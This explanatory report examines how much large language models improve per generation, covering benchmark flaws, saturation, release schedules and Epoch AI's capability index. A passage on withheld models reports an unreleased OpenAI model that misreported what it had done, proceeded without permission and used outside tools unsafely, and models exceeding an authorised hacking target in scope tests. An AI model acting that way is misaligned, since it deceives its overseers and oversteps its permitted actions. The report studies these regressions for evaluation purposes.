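# How fast large language models improve between generations, and whether their known limitations keep shrinking

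## What counts as a model generation, a limitation and an improvement

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next "token", usually a word or part of one. Products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Developers replace the models often, and researchers then check whether each new one still has the old one's faults, such as invented facts or failed reasoning. The results are easy to misread because "new model", "limitation" and "improvement" can each mean several things.

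### How developers make a model

Training starts with pretraining, in which developers have the network predict each next token in an enormous body of text. When a prediction is off, an algorithm slightly adjusts the network's "weights", the strengths of its internal connections. All later training is called post-training, and it turns the text predictor into a model that answers questions and follows instructions.

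Much of post-training is reinforcement learning: the model produces outputs, a grader scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The scores may reflect human raters' preferences, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or come from an automatic check of whether a maths answer is right or a program runs. Developers have relied on automatic checks to build reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. The *AI Index Report 2026*, Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 whose training compared groups of outputs against predefined rules.

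Pretraining and post-training have different effects, as OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows. On multiple-choice exam questions, GPT-4 did equally well on average before and after post-training with RLHF. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, GPT-4 was only slightly ahead of its predecessor GPT-3.5 after pretraining and improved much more after RLHF. But post-training also worsened the model's calibration, meaning how well its confidence in an answer matches its chance of being right.

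A model generation is a developer's new main model or numbered update, compared with the model it replaces. Version numbers are a poor guide to what changed. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI used to multiply its training compute by around 100 with each whole-number GPT, but GPT-5 probably took less compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. In Epoch AI's rough illustration, a model given $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the newer post-training could match one given $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of the older post-training.

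OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called GPT-5.5 "a new base, as a new pre-train" in April 2026, despite its half-step number, according to the tracking page *GPT 6*. OpenAI's announcement of the next whole-number model, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits investment in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together. The company described that model's training run as its largest ever, on more than 100,000 GPUs (specialised chips), according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

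Scores can also rise without new weights, through a change in reasoning effort (the setting for how much computation a model uses before it answers) or in the scaffold (the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concluded that, since January 2025, gains had come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, whereas earlier gains had come mostly from bigger models, more data and more initial training. GPT-5.1, for instance, adjusts its reasoning effort to the difficulty of the task. Stanford HAI lists it at about 76.3% on a coding test where GPT-5 had about 72.8%, but those two scores don't show how much of the difference came from better weights and how much from better use of reasoning effort.

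The testing procedure can also change between generations. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, OpenAI reported 57.1% for GPT-3.5 and 92.0% for GPT-4. OpenAI disclosed that it prompted GPT-4 to reason step by step, while the GPT-3.5 entry lists only worked examples. It also disclosed that GPT-4's pretraining data included part of GSM8K's training set. Some of the 35-point gain probably came from the prompt and from training on those problems.

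### Three kinds of limitation

Most claims about weaknesses are based on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. A model's failure on a benchmark task can have three quite different explanations.

A model may fail at a task because it lacks the ability. GPT-4 generally had no knowledge of events after September 2021, because its pretraining data mostly stopped there, and rephrasing a question would not have helped. Only new training or an outside source of information can fix such a gap.

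A model can also have an ability but use it unreliably, which shows up when it attempts the same problem repeatedly. A model that solves a problem in 40 of 64 tries has the ability, but a single try will fail more than a third of the time. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, argued that the field had neglected this kind of failure because researchers tend to retire a benchmark once models reach 90 or 95%, so nobody works on the last few points. They cleaned up samples of fifteen old benchmarks until a perfect score was possible, then tested the leading models of January 2025. On most of the tasks, no model got everything right. In one question, someone stirs coffee with a pen and regrets it because "it got full of ink". Most of the models gave the wrong answer when asked whether "it" was the pen or the coffee. Those models are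 old now and newer ones may not make the same mistakes, but a model that can do a task still may not do it every time.

The remaining possibility is that the test is broken. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks taken from real bug reports, and hidden tests decide whether a model's fix works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers reviewed 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 runs, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the tasks, the hidden tests required specific implementation details. For example, one task's tests import a function whose name is never mentioned in the task description, so many correct solutions crash. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features that the description left out.

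That comes to about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, and the true number could be higher because the engineers looked only at tasks o3 struggled with. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so flawed tasks could account for most of the apparent remaining weakness in AI programming.

Simpler tests have the same problem. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) found a GSM8K question for which the automatic grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". They used statistical patterns in models' answers to pick out the 50 most suspicious questions in each of nine benchmarks, and reviewers confirmed flaws in as many as 42 of the 50. Because these questions were selected for looking wrong, that share is not an estimate of the error rate in a whole benchmark. Such flaws can change how models rank. Truong and colleagues note that DeepSeek-R1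 was third from the bottom on GSM8K before an earlier clean-up and second from the top after it.

The three causes need different remedies, and only two of them concern the model. If a benchmark's owners correct errors in its answer key, an apparent limitation can disappear without any change to the model.

### What a score can hide

Accuracy doesn't measure how a model fails. A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. A model abstains when it says "I don't know" instead of answering. Suppose an older model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and 20 incorrectly, and abstains on 30, while its successor answers 60 correctly and 35 incorrectly, and abstains on 5. The successor's accuracy is ten points higher, but it also gives 15 more false answers. The accuracy score doesn't reflect that increase because wrong answers and abstentions both score zero.

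Tests of abstention are hard to write, too. SQuAD2.0, a reading test, includes questions whose answers are not in the accompanying passage. Vendrow and colleagues found that many of these questions made little sense. One was "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?", which a hired writer had produced by changing one word of a real question.

Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies, in a model's training data. To look for it, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from three developers about SWE-bench Verified. All three could reproduce the original human-written fix or exact details of the task text for at least some tasks. OpenAI first became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's staff had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description didn't ask for, and GPT-5.2 recalled in its written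 reasoning which software version had introduced it. A model with no exposure to the answers should have failed this task, so contamination was hiding the flaw in its tests.

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a saturation index, e^(−R²), where R is the gap between the first and fifth best scores divided by the statistical uncertainty of that gap. An index near 1 means the benchmark can't distinguish the top models. On a 1,000-question benchmark where the best model scores 95% and the fifth best scores 93%, the index is about 0.89. If the fifth best scores 80% instead, the index is about 0.03.

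By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks Akhtar and colleagues studied were highly saturated. That count is sensitive to how the formula handles benchmark size. To keep very large benchmarks from dominating, the formula treats 1,000 questions as if they were about 32, which inflates the uncertainty. If all 1,000 are counted, the first example drops from 0.89 to 0.03 as well. When Akhtar and colleagues reran their analysis with every question counted, the ranking of benchmarks changed little (a correlation of 0.92), but fewer than one in five stayed in the same saturation band, though most moved only to a neighbouring one.

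They also distinguish saturation from stagnation, in which the top models' scores cluster well below the maximum. A stagnant benchmark may start to separate models again after a change in technique. Reaching human level doesn't prove that a benchmark is saturated, since models can pass the human score and still differ from one another.

### Points gained and errors removed

A five-point gain removes a larger share of a model's errors when the starting score is higher. A rise from 90% to 95% cuts errors from 10 per hundred questions to 5, or by half. A rise from 50% to 55% cuts them from 50 to 45, or by a tenth. The share of errors removed is the gain divided by the difference between 100% and the starting score.

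The choice of measure changes which improvements look large. These are scores that OpenAI published for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with the last two columns calculated from them:

| Benchmark | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Points gained | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 48.1% | 67.0% | 18.9 | 36% |
| MMLU (57 academic and professional subjects) | 70.0% | 86.4% | 16.4 | 55% |
| HellaSwag (everyday common sense) | 85.5% | 95.3% | 9.8 | 68% |
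| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 81.6% | 87.5% | 5.9 | 32% |

Programming gained the most points. Common sense gained about half as many and lost nearly twice the share of its errors.

The better measure depends on how the model is used. When people bear the consequences of its mistakes, as with medical or legal answers, the relative drop in errors matters more, because halving the errors halves the damage. When failures do little harm and a checker catches them, the gain in percentage points is the fairer measure, because each extra success is worth about the same whatever the starting score.

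Another way to compare gains is to put them on a common scale of ability. In the Rasch model, which Truong and colleagues use to spot bad questions, a test-taker of ability θ has a 1/(1 + e^−(θ−z)) chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty z. If the questions are equally difficult, raising a score from 50% to 55% takes an ability gain of 0.20, while raising it from 90% to 95% takes 0.75, almost four times as much.

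Percentage reductions in errors can mislead when scores are near 100%, though. On a 200-question test, a model that goes from 99% to 99.5% halves its errors by correcting one answer. Faulty questions distort the reductions further. Vendrow and colleagues estimate that about 5% of GSM8K questions contain errors (they discarded 26 of the 300 they sampled). If a grader marks every model wrong on that 5%, a flawless model scores 95%. A model that improves from 90% to 94% has then cut its measured errors by 40% and its real errors by 80%.

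### Old failures and new models

Researchers have both overestimated and underestimated progress for years. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) addressed underestimation, the less familiar error. He complained that his colleagues kept citing the failures of outdated models as if they were failures of current ones. His main example was a 2017 experiment in which Robin Jia and Percy Liang altered reading-comprehension passages to fool the models of the day without fooling people. The best system they studied scored 39 out of 100 on the harder version of the test. By 2019 a newer model had scored 69, roughly halving the shortfall, but later papers still cited the 2017 result as a fact about "current deep learning systems".

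Part of the problem was that published analyses lagged behind the newest models. Bowman sampled ten papers analysing language models from a 2021 conference, and none covered a model released after the summer of 2019. Anyone reading the literature would have compared the successes of the newest systems with the weaknesses of much older ones. He proposed that anyone reporting a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it is significantly less capable than the current best, and whether the test was designed to trick that model or a similar one. He proposed no matching rule for successes, arguing that developers deliberately preserve successes in the next generation and try to eliminate failures.

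That is a good reason to retest a weakness, but not to assume it has gone. GPT-4 is an example from two years later. OpenAI reported that it scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 on internal factuality tests. The same document listed invented facts and reasoning errors among GPT-4's limitations, and said these were similar to those of earlier GPT models. The problem had become smaller but was still unsolved. Bowman's point about trick tests also applies here, since OpenAI had designed the factuality questions to be adversarial. If its staff chose some of them because an earlier model got them wrong, a later model would almost automatically do better on them.

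A weakness can shrink a great deal from one generation to the next and still be there. How fast have particular weaknesses shrunk on comparable tests? Are they still shrinking, or have some levelled off or come back? How well could anyone have predicted these changes from earlier models?

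## How often new models are released and how much each one adds

How much a model improves on the previous generation depends partly on how long the developer waited to release it. The same year of progress appears as one large jump in a single launch or as several small ones in monthly releases.

### Release dates

Google keeps a public log for developers who use its Gemini models, with launch dates going back to December 2023. The table below lists each new version in Google's main lines by the date developers could first use it, even as a preview. Until Gemini 4, those lines were Pro, the flagship, and Flash, which is faster and cheaper. The table leaves out image, audio and robotics models, the lighter Flash-Lite models, and revisions that kept the same version number.

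| Google model | First available | Days since previous |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 13 December 2023 | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9 April 2024 | 118 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10 May 2024 | 31 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11 December 2024 | 215 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 5 February 2025 | 56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17 April 2025 | 23 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 215 |
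| Gemini 3 Flash | 17 December 2025 | 29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 64 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19 May 2026 | 89 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 21 July 2026 | 63 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 August 2026 | 23 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 September 2026 | 20 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October 2026 | 41 |

Two more models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Neon, had been released by 18 November. That makes three releases in 2024, five in 2025 and eight so far in 2026. The median gap between releases fell from 118 days in 2024 to 48 in 2025, and then to between 32 and 39 in 2026, depending on Carbon's exact release date. These medians are rough because each is based on only a handful of gaps.

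Most of the acceleration came from Google's cheaper Flash line. Fortune (2026) counted four Flash models in 106 days and noted that the flagship had not kept up. Google took 238 days to get from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro and 236 days to get from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 4 Argon, its next "most capable" model, so on that comparison the flagship schedule barely changed.

Anthropic has released new Opus models about as often as Google has released models across its whole range. Claude Opus 4.1's identifier is dated 5 August 2025. Anthropic then released versions 4.5, 4.6, 4.7, 4.8 and 5, followed by 5.5 on 22 September 2026, according to its *Claude Platform release notes*. That is six new versions in 413 days, or one every 69 days on average. Anthropic also has a more powerful line, Fable, which it updated twice in the five months after its June launch.

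The three companies' schedules overlap, so the field as a whole moves faster than any one of them. These are their main releases in the autumn of 2026, without the cheaper models that Anthropic and OpenAI released alongside them:

| Date in 2026 | Developer | Model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 |
| 2 September | Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
| 3 September | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra |
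| 22 September | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| 13 October | Google | Gemini 4 Argon |
| Between 13 October and 18 November | Google | Gemini 4 Carbon |
| 9 November | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Mid-November | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| By 18 November | Google | Gemini 4 Neon |

Nine models in 78 days is about one every ten days.

Old models are also withdrawn quickly, which makes it harder to act on Bowman's complaint about outdated evidence. Eight weeks after launching Gemini 3.7 Flash, Google began sending all requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. It will start redirecting Argon requests to Carbon on 15 December, nine weeks after Argon's launch, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*. Researchers who test Argon for faults in October and repeat the test under the same model name in late December will therefore be testing Carbon.

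### Gain per release and gain per year

When a developer releases models more often, each one adds less on average, even if the annual pace of progress stays the same. If a capability index rose a steady 15 points a year, Google's three releases in 2024 would have added an average of 5 points each, and its eight in 2026 fewer than 2 each. Anyone who compared each model only with its predecessor would think progress had slowed badly.

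Progress can even speed up while each new model adds less. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data in 2026. It estimated that the company was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story carried by WPXI. If a developer doubles its annual gain but releases four times as many models, each model adds half as much as before, on average.

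Small gains are also harder to measure. If rerunning a test can shift a score by a point in either direction, a 5-point gain is obvious, but a 1.5-point gain may be mostly chance. Comparing models a year apart avoids much of this problem.

Google released Argon, Carbon and Gemini 4 Neon within 36 days. On 18 November, Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests models independently, said Google was continuing to accelerate its releases. It described Neon as slightly more intelligent than Carbon, at about 17% lower cost per task. A small gain was to be expected in so short a time, even if Google's models were improving quickly over the year. The lower cost is also an improvement, though an index of test scores doesn't measure it.

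Top models are also overtaken sooner than they used to be. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale estimated from many benchmarks, for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. As of July 2026, OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest lead, at a little over three months.

GPT-4's long lead could mean that steps between models used to be bigger or that rivals were slower to catch up, and we can't tell which from the length of the lead alone. A 10-point lead lasts a year if the best rival gains 10 points a year, but only three months if the rival gains 40 points a year.

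### Why version numbers don't mark equal steps

Developers choose version numbers themselves, and no rule ties a number to an amount of progress. For example, OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra includes scores on version 4.1.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of several benchmarks. The score rose from 62.1 for Claude Fable 5 to 65.7 for Fable 5.1, which is twelve times the gain from GPT-5.6 Sol (60.9) to GPT-6 Astra (61.2).

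The measured gain depends just as much on the index version. GPT-5.6 Sol scores 47 on version 4.3, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 Sol vs Gemma 4 26B A4B*. Artificial Analysis put Astra at 53, level with Fable 5.1. Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol was 0.3 points on the previous version and is 6 on this one, so scores from the two versions can't be compared directly. Version 4.3 includes Terminal-Bench 4.0 and AutomationBench-AA, two tests on which Astra improved a lot.

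Google's version numbers are also irregular. *Gemini Takes the Lead* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro took first place on the Intelligence Index at the same price as its predecessor. The Flash line went from 3 to 3.5, and later from 3.6 to 3.8 in 43 days. Argon, Carbon and Neon are different models, all numbered 4.

Google's move to a new whole number, Gemini 4, went with a new round of pretraining. In July 2026 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that the next generation of frontier models would need "much larger base models" and that Google was training Gemini 4, as 9to5Google (2026) reported. He also promised continued updates to the Flash models, with releases "almost at a monthly cadence". Other developers don't always reserve whole numbers for newly pretrained models, and GPT-5 is one exception.

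### Uneven gains in GPT-6 Astra

A single index score also hides how differently a model's abilities can change. These are Artificial Analysis' results for GPT-6 Astra and the model it replaced:

| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Tasks in a computer's command line | 40% | 59% |
| AutomationBench-AA | Business workflows | 60% | 69% |
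| GDP.pdf | Reasoning over professional documents | 27% | 31% |
| DeepSWE | Programming | 72% | 68% |
| AA-Briefcase | Multi-week office projects | – | About 90 Elo points higher |
| GDPval-AA v2 | Work tasks from 44 occupations | – | About 45 Elo points lower |

Elo ratings come from head-to-head comparisons. Under the standard formula, a model 45 points behind another wins about 44% of their contests, and a model 90 points ahead wins about 63%. The fall on GDPval-AA was therefore modest, but the test is meant to resemble paid work, and OpenAI presented the model as a step change in professional work.

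Artificial Analysis noticed that Astra took fewer turns (rounds of acting and seeing the result) per GDPval task than other models, which may explain the drop. Astra averaged 24 at its highest reasoning effort, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60 for Claude Fable 5.1. It may have stopped before the work was as good as it could make it. If so, the drop is due more to stopping early than to lost ability, and a prompt or scaffold that kept the model working might reverse it. The turn counts alone don't show whether this is the cause. Astra did better on AA-Briefcase, which also involves long office work, although its presentation rating fell there.

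Comparing results from different testers helps show which changes are reliable. Astra's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 rose by about 20 points in all three runs: from 37.3% to 57.9% in OpenAI's own run, from 40% to 59% in Artificial Analysis's main index, and from 37% to 56% in its separate test of coding agents. On DeepSWE, Artificial Analysis measured a drop from 72% to 68%, while OpenAI, using version 1.1 of the test, reported a rise from 72.7% to 74.1%. Changes this small can reverse with the test version or the scaffold, so they are weak evidence in either direction.

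Even within OpenAI's table, the gains range from very large to negligible. The score rose from 0.19 to 0.84 on a test of transcribing printed string quartets, but only from 59.9% to 60.3% on LifeSciBench, a life-science test. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, Astra gained only 1.4 points, but GPT-5.6 Sol had already scored 94.6%, so Astra removed about a quarter of the remaining errors. The test has only 198 questions, though, so that gain is about three questions. On Terminal-Bench, Astra removed about a third of the remaining errors.

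Artificial Analysis found that, at maximum effort, Astra cost about 60% more per task than GPT-5.6 Sol on its main index. Astra also gave fewer false answers on a test of factual knowledge.

### When a capability exists and when the public gets it

Developers choose when to release a model, so its capabilities may be months older than its release date. Sometimes it is also unclear which date to use. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, revised previews in May and June, and a stable version on 17 June. The choice of date could move the model's position on a trend line by up to 84 days.

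OpenAI was testing GPT-6 Astra well before its launch. On 7 August 2026 the company said it could not rule out that the model had "critical" cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September Seetharaman reported that internal tests had found Astra significantly more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's best public model. OpenAI released Astra two days later to a limited set of organisations, and to paying users over the following days. At launch the model refused advanced security work, such as writing proof-of-concept attacks, but OpenAI planned to loosen this restriction for selected defenders in the coming weeks.

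Anthropic held Mythos back for longer. Amodei wrote in October that the delay ran from February to June, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches commentary critical of the company. In April, Anthropic announced that partners were already using a preview to find software vulnerabilities. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Only approved customers got Mythos 5, which has the same capabilities without Fable's safety filters, Aesop Academy (2026) reported. A chart that dates this capability by its public release puts it about four months late, longer than the gap between most generations in the tables above.

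Some models are never released. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but on 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company was scrapping the release over safety concerns (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, according to Mint's reprint of the Journal's article, *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had regressed in two areas: it was less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI's next flagship release was GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

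OpenAI gave models a difficult or impossible hacking task and checked whether they went beyond the authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The next model got worse at staying within its scope, but OpenAI didn't release it, so a comparison of public models misses that regression. Comparing only released models makes progress look smoother on the faults that developers check for before launch.

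Developers can also delay a model before they start training it. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. The company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Tech Trenches points out that outsiders can't check the original start date. However, Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its October share prospectus. Fable 5.2 still came out in November. Any effect on the release tables will appear in 2027 at the earliest.

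Amodei called a six-week delay "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He was comparing the delay with one company's lead. But rivals are free to keep training during the delay, so the field as a whole may lose much less than six weeks.

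## Combined benchmark indices and the pace of progress

No single benchmark can measure progress over several years, because each one is informative for only part of that time. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, note that OpenAI's first two GPT models would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, although the second was much more capable. At the other extreme, o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande. Researchers who want a longer record have to combine benchmarks. Epoch AI does this with a statistical method from educational testing, and Artificial Analysis takes a weighted average.

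### How item response theory links different tests

Exam designers use item response theory to compare students who sat different papers. In its common two-parameter form, the probability of a correct answer is

σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x).

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is the question's discrimination, or how sharply it separates strong test-takers from weak ones. If ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. The Rasch model, which Truong and colleagues used to find faulty questions, is the special case in which a is always 1.

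Suppose that model A scores 50% on an old test and model C scores 50% on a new one. Nobody gave A and C the same test, but model B took both, scoring 80% on the old test and 20% on the new one. If both tests have a discrimination of 1, B is enough to link them:

1. Set the old test's difficulty at 0. A scored 50% on it, so A's ability is also 0.
2. B's odds of success on the old test are 4 to 1. The ability that produces those odds is the natural logarithm of 4, or 1.39.
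3. B's odds on the new test are 1 to 4, so that test's difficulty is 1.39 above B's ability, at 2.77.
4. C scored 50% on the new test, so C's ability is 2.77.

C is therefore 2.77 units above A. The formula also predicts that C would get 94% on the old test and A would get 6% on the new one, though nobody has measured either score.

The estimated progress from A to C depends on the tests' discrimination. If the new test's discrimination is 2 instead of 1, B's score of 20% puts it only 0.69 below that test's difficulty, and C's estimated ability is 2.08. The estimated progress is then a quarter smaller, even though the scores are the same.

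Real benchmarks differ at least this much. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, which tests whether models can write machine-learning code, with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), but WeirdML's slope is 0.08 and ARC-AGI's is 0.21. A model whose ECI score rises from 140 to 150 would be expected to go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

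Epoch AI treats each benchmark as a single question and a model's score as its probability of answering correctly. It фits each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope together, so that the predicted scores are as close as possible to the reported ones. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covered about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The current index uses 41 benchmarks and gives a range of plausible values for each model. It includes only models with at least four scores between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% provide little information about ability.

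The zero and the unit of such a scale are arbitrary. Adding 100 to every ability and difficulty leaves all the predictions the same, and so does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues set WinoGrande's difficulty at 0, which gave GPT-5 an ability of 2.65. Epoch AI now fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Because the zero is arbitrary, these scores don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

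The method also assumes that one number can sum up a model, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is false. The index still works fairly well, explaining 71% of the variation in scores on average across benchmarks with more than 25 scores. Claude models scored higher than the index predicted on SWE-bench Verified and lower on GeoBench, a test that uses images, while Google's models tended to do the reverse.

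### The evidence that progress sped up

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the record ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards. Epoch AI extended the index back to December 2021 for this analysis, but warned that scores from before 2023 were very uncertain. The article also cites a similar change in METR's time horizon, which measures how long humans take to complete tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Growth in the time horizon became 40% faster in October 2024.

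Epoch AI noted that the change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models. But OpenAI didn't release the first of these, o1-preview and o1-mini, until September 2024, five months after the apparent break in the ECI. A LessWrong post, *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, describes the same problem in METR's data. By its estimate, the faster trend began in February or March 2024 and includes several models without built-in reasoning.

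Epoch AI returned to the question on 16 April 2026. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests four measures:

- the ECI, with a score for GPT-3.5 added to extend it back to March 2022
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon
- a maths index, which Epoch AI built with item response theory from results on individual questions in several maths benchmarks
- an index built in the same way from WeirdML V2

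Epoch AI compared eight curves for each measure. In the formulas below, y is the score, t is time in years, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data.

| Curve | Formula | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | y = k + mt | A constant pace |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | Reasoning models start from their own level and have their own constant pace |
| Piecewise linear | One line, with at most one break | A constant pace that may change once |
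| Log-augmented linear | y = k + t(m + n ln t) | A pace that rises ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | y = k + mt + nt² | A pace that rises steadily |
| Power law | y = k + m(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | A pace that rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | y = k + me^(nt) | A pace that grows by a fixed percentage |
| Hyperbolic | y = k + m/(t₀ − t) | A score that becomes infinite on a particular date |

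A curve with more parameters nearly always fits past data better, whether or not it describes a real trend. Epoch AI therefore judged the curves by how well they predicted data not used to fit them. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to scores up to June 2024 and measured how far the predictions missed later scores. It then added the next observation, refitted the curves and repeated the process, a method called expanding-window cross-validation. Epoch AI chose in advance to rank the curves mainly by their errors over the following six months.

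Developers now release models more often, so counting each release equally gives the later period more weight and could distort the result. To correct for this, Epoch AI also ran the analysis on daily values, drawing straight lines between successive record scores so that every day counted equally. It also tried two other versions of the data, one limited to the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The broad conclusions held in every version.

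The ECI, the time horizon and the maths index all showed strong evidence of acceleration. Separating reasoning from non-reasoning models gave the best predictions across the three. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. But several other accelerating curves did nearly as well on any one measure, so Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate or say with confidence whether the pace had changed once or was still rising. Epoch AI also chose where to divide the models after seeing how they had performed, which gave the reasoning split an advantage.

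On WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best, with no sign of acceleration.

In an update using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI estimated the pace of improvement at 14 ECI points a year for reasoning models and 6 for non-reasoning models. The top score among reasoning models rose almost linearly, from 136.6 for o1-mini in September 2024 to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. No model released in July or August beat Fable 5, so by mid-August the trend line was about two points above the best score. That gap is within the range Epoch AI allows for chance.

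These trend lines may explain the puzzle about dates. On 12 September 2024, the line for reasoning models was 4.7 points above the line for non-reasoning models. Extended backwards, it would cross the slower line in early February 2024. The common method of fitting two connected segments can't represent a sudden jump, so it tends to place the bend too early. An estimated break in spring 2024 is therefore compatible with a real change in September. This explanation is incomplete, since some non-reasoning models were also improving quickly, and Epoch AI says the split isn't clean. Developers also began using more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer at about the same time.

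The estimated acceleration also depends on the starting point. Epoch AI's slower line begins with GPT-4, which was an unusually large advance. The June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo scores 113.0 and the original GPT-4 scores 126.2, a difference of almost a year of progress at the recent pace. The record then barely moved for nearly twelve months, with Claude 3 Opus raising it by 0.3 points in February 2024. Starting the trend at GPT-4 leaves out the jump but includes the lull after it, which makes early progress look slower. This may partly explain why Epoch AI's first analysis, which went further back, found 8 points a year for the early period instead of 6. Both analyses show an acceleration, but the ratio between the early and recent paces is less certain than the round numbers make it seem.

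The ECI also measures progress over years much better than progress over a single generation. Fable 5 scored 0.8 points above the previous record holder, GPT-5.5 Pro, but the plausible range for its score, 159.3 to 165.8, covers more than five months of progress at the current pace.

### What a point on the scale is worth

All of these comparisons treat a point gained in 2023 as equal to a point gained in 2026. Epoch AI's *FAQ* calls the scale linear and says that, in theory, going from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as going from 140 to 150. Critics of such indices object that ability has no natural unit, so equal gains in points may not be equal gains in ability.

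The worked example illustrates the objection. A, B and C had abilities of 0, 1.39 and 2.77, so the step from A to B was as big as the step from B to C. If we replace each ability θ with s = e^θ and transform the difficulties in the same way, the abilities become 1, 4 and 16, and the second step is four times the size of the first. We can then rewrite the formula so that the chance of success is s divided by the sum of s and the test's transformed difficulty, and it predicts exactly the same scores as before. We therefore couldn't use test results to determine which scale is right. Epoch AI gets evenly spaced points because it assumes a particular S-shaped curve, and a different curve would space the models differently.

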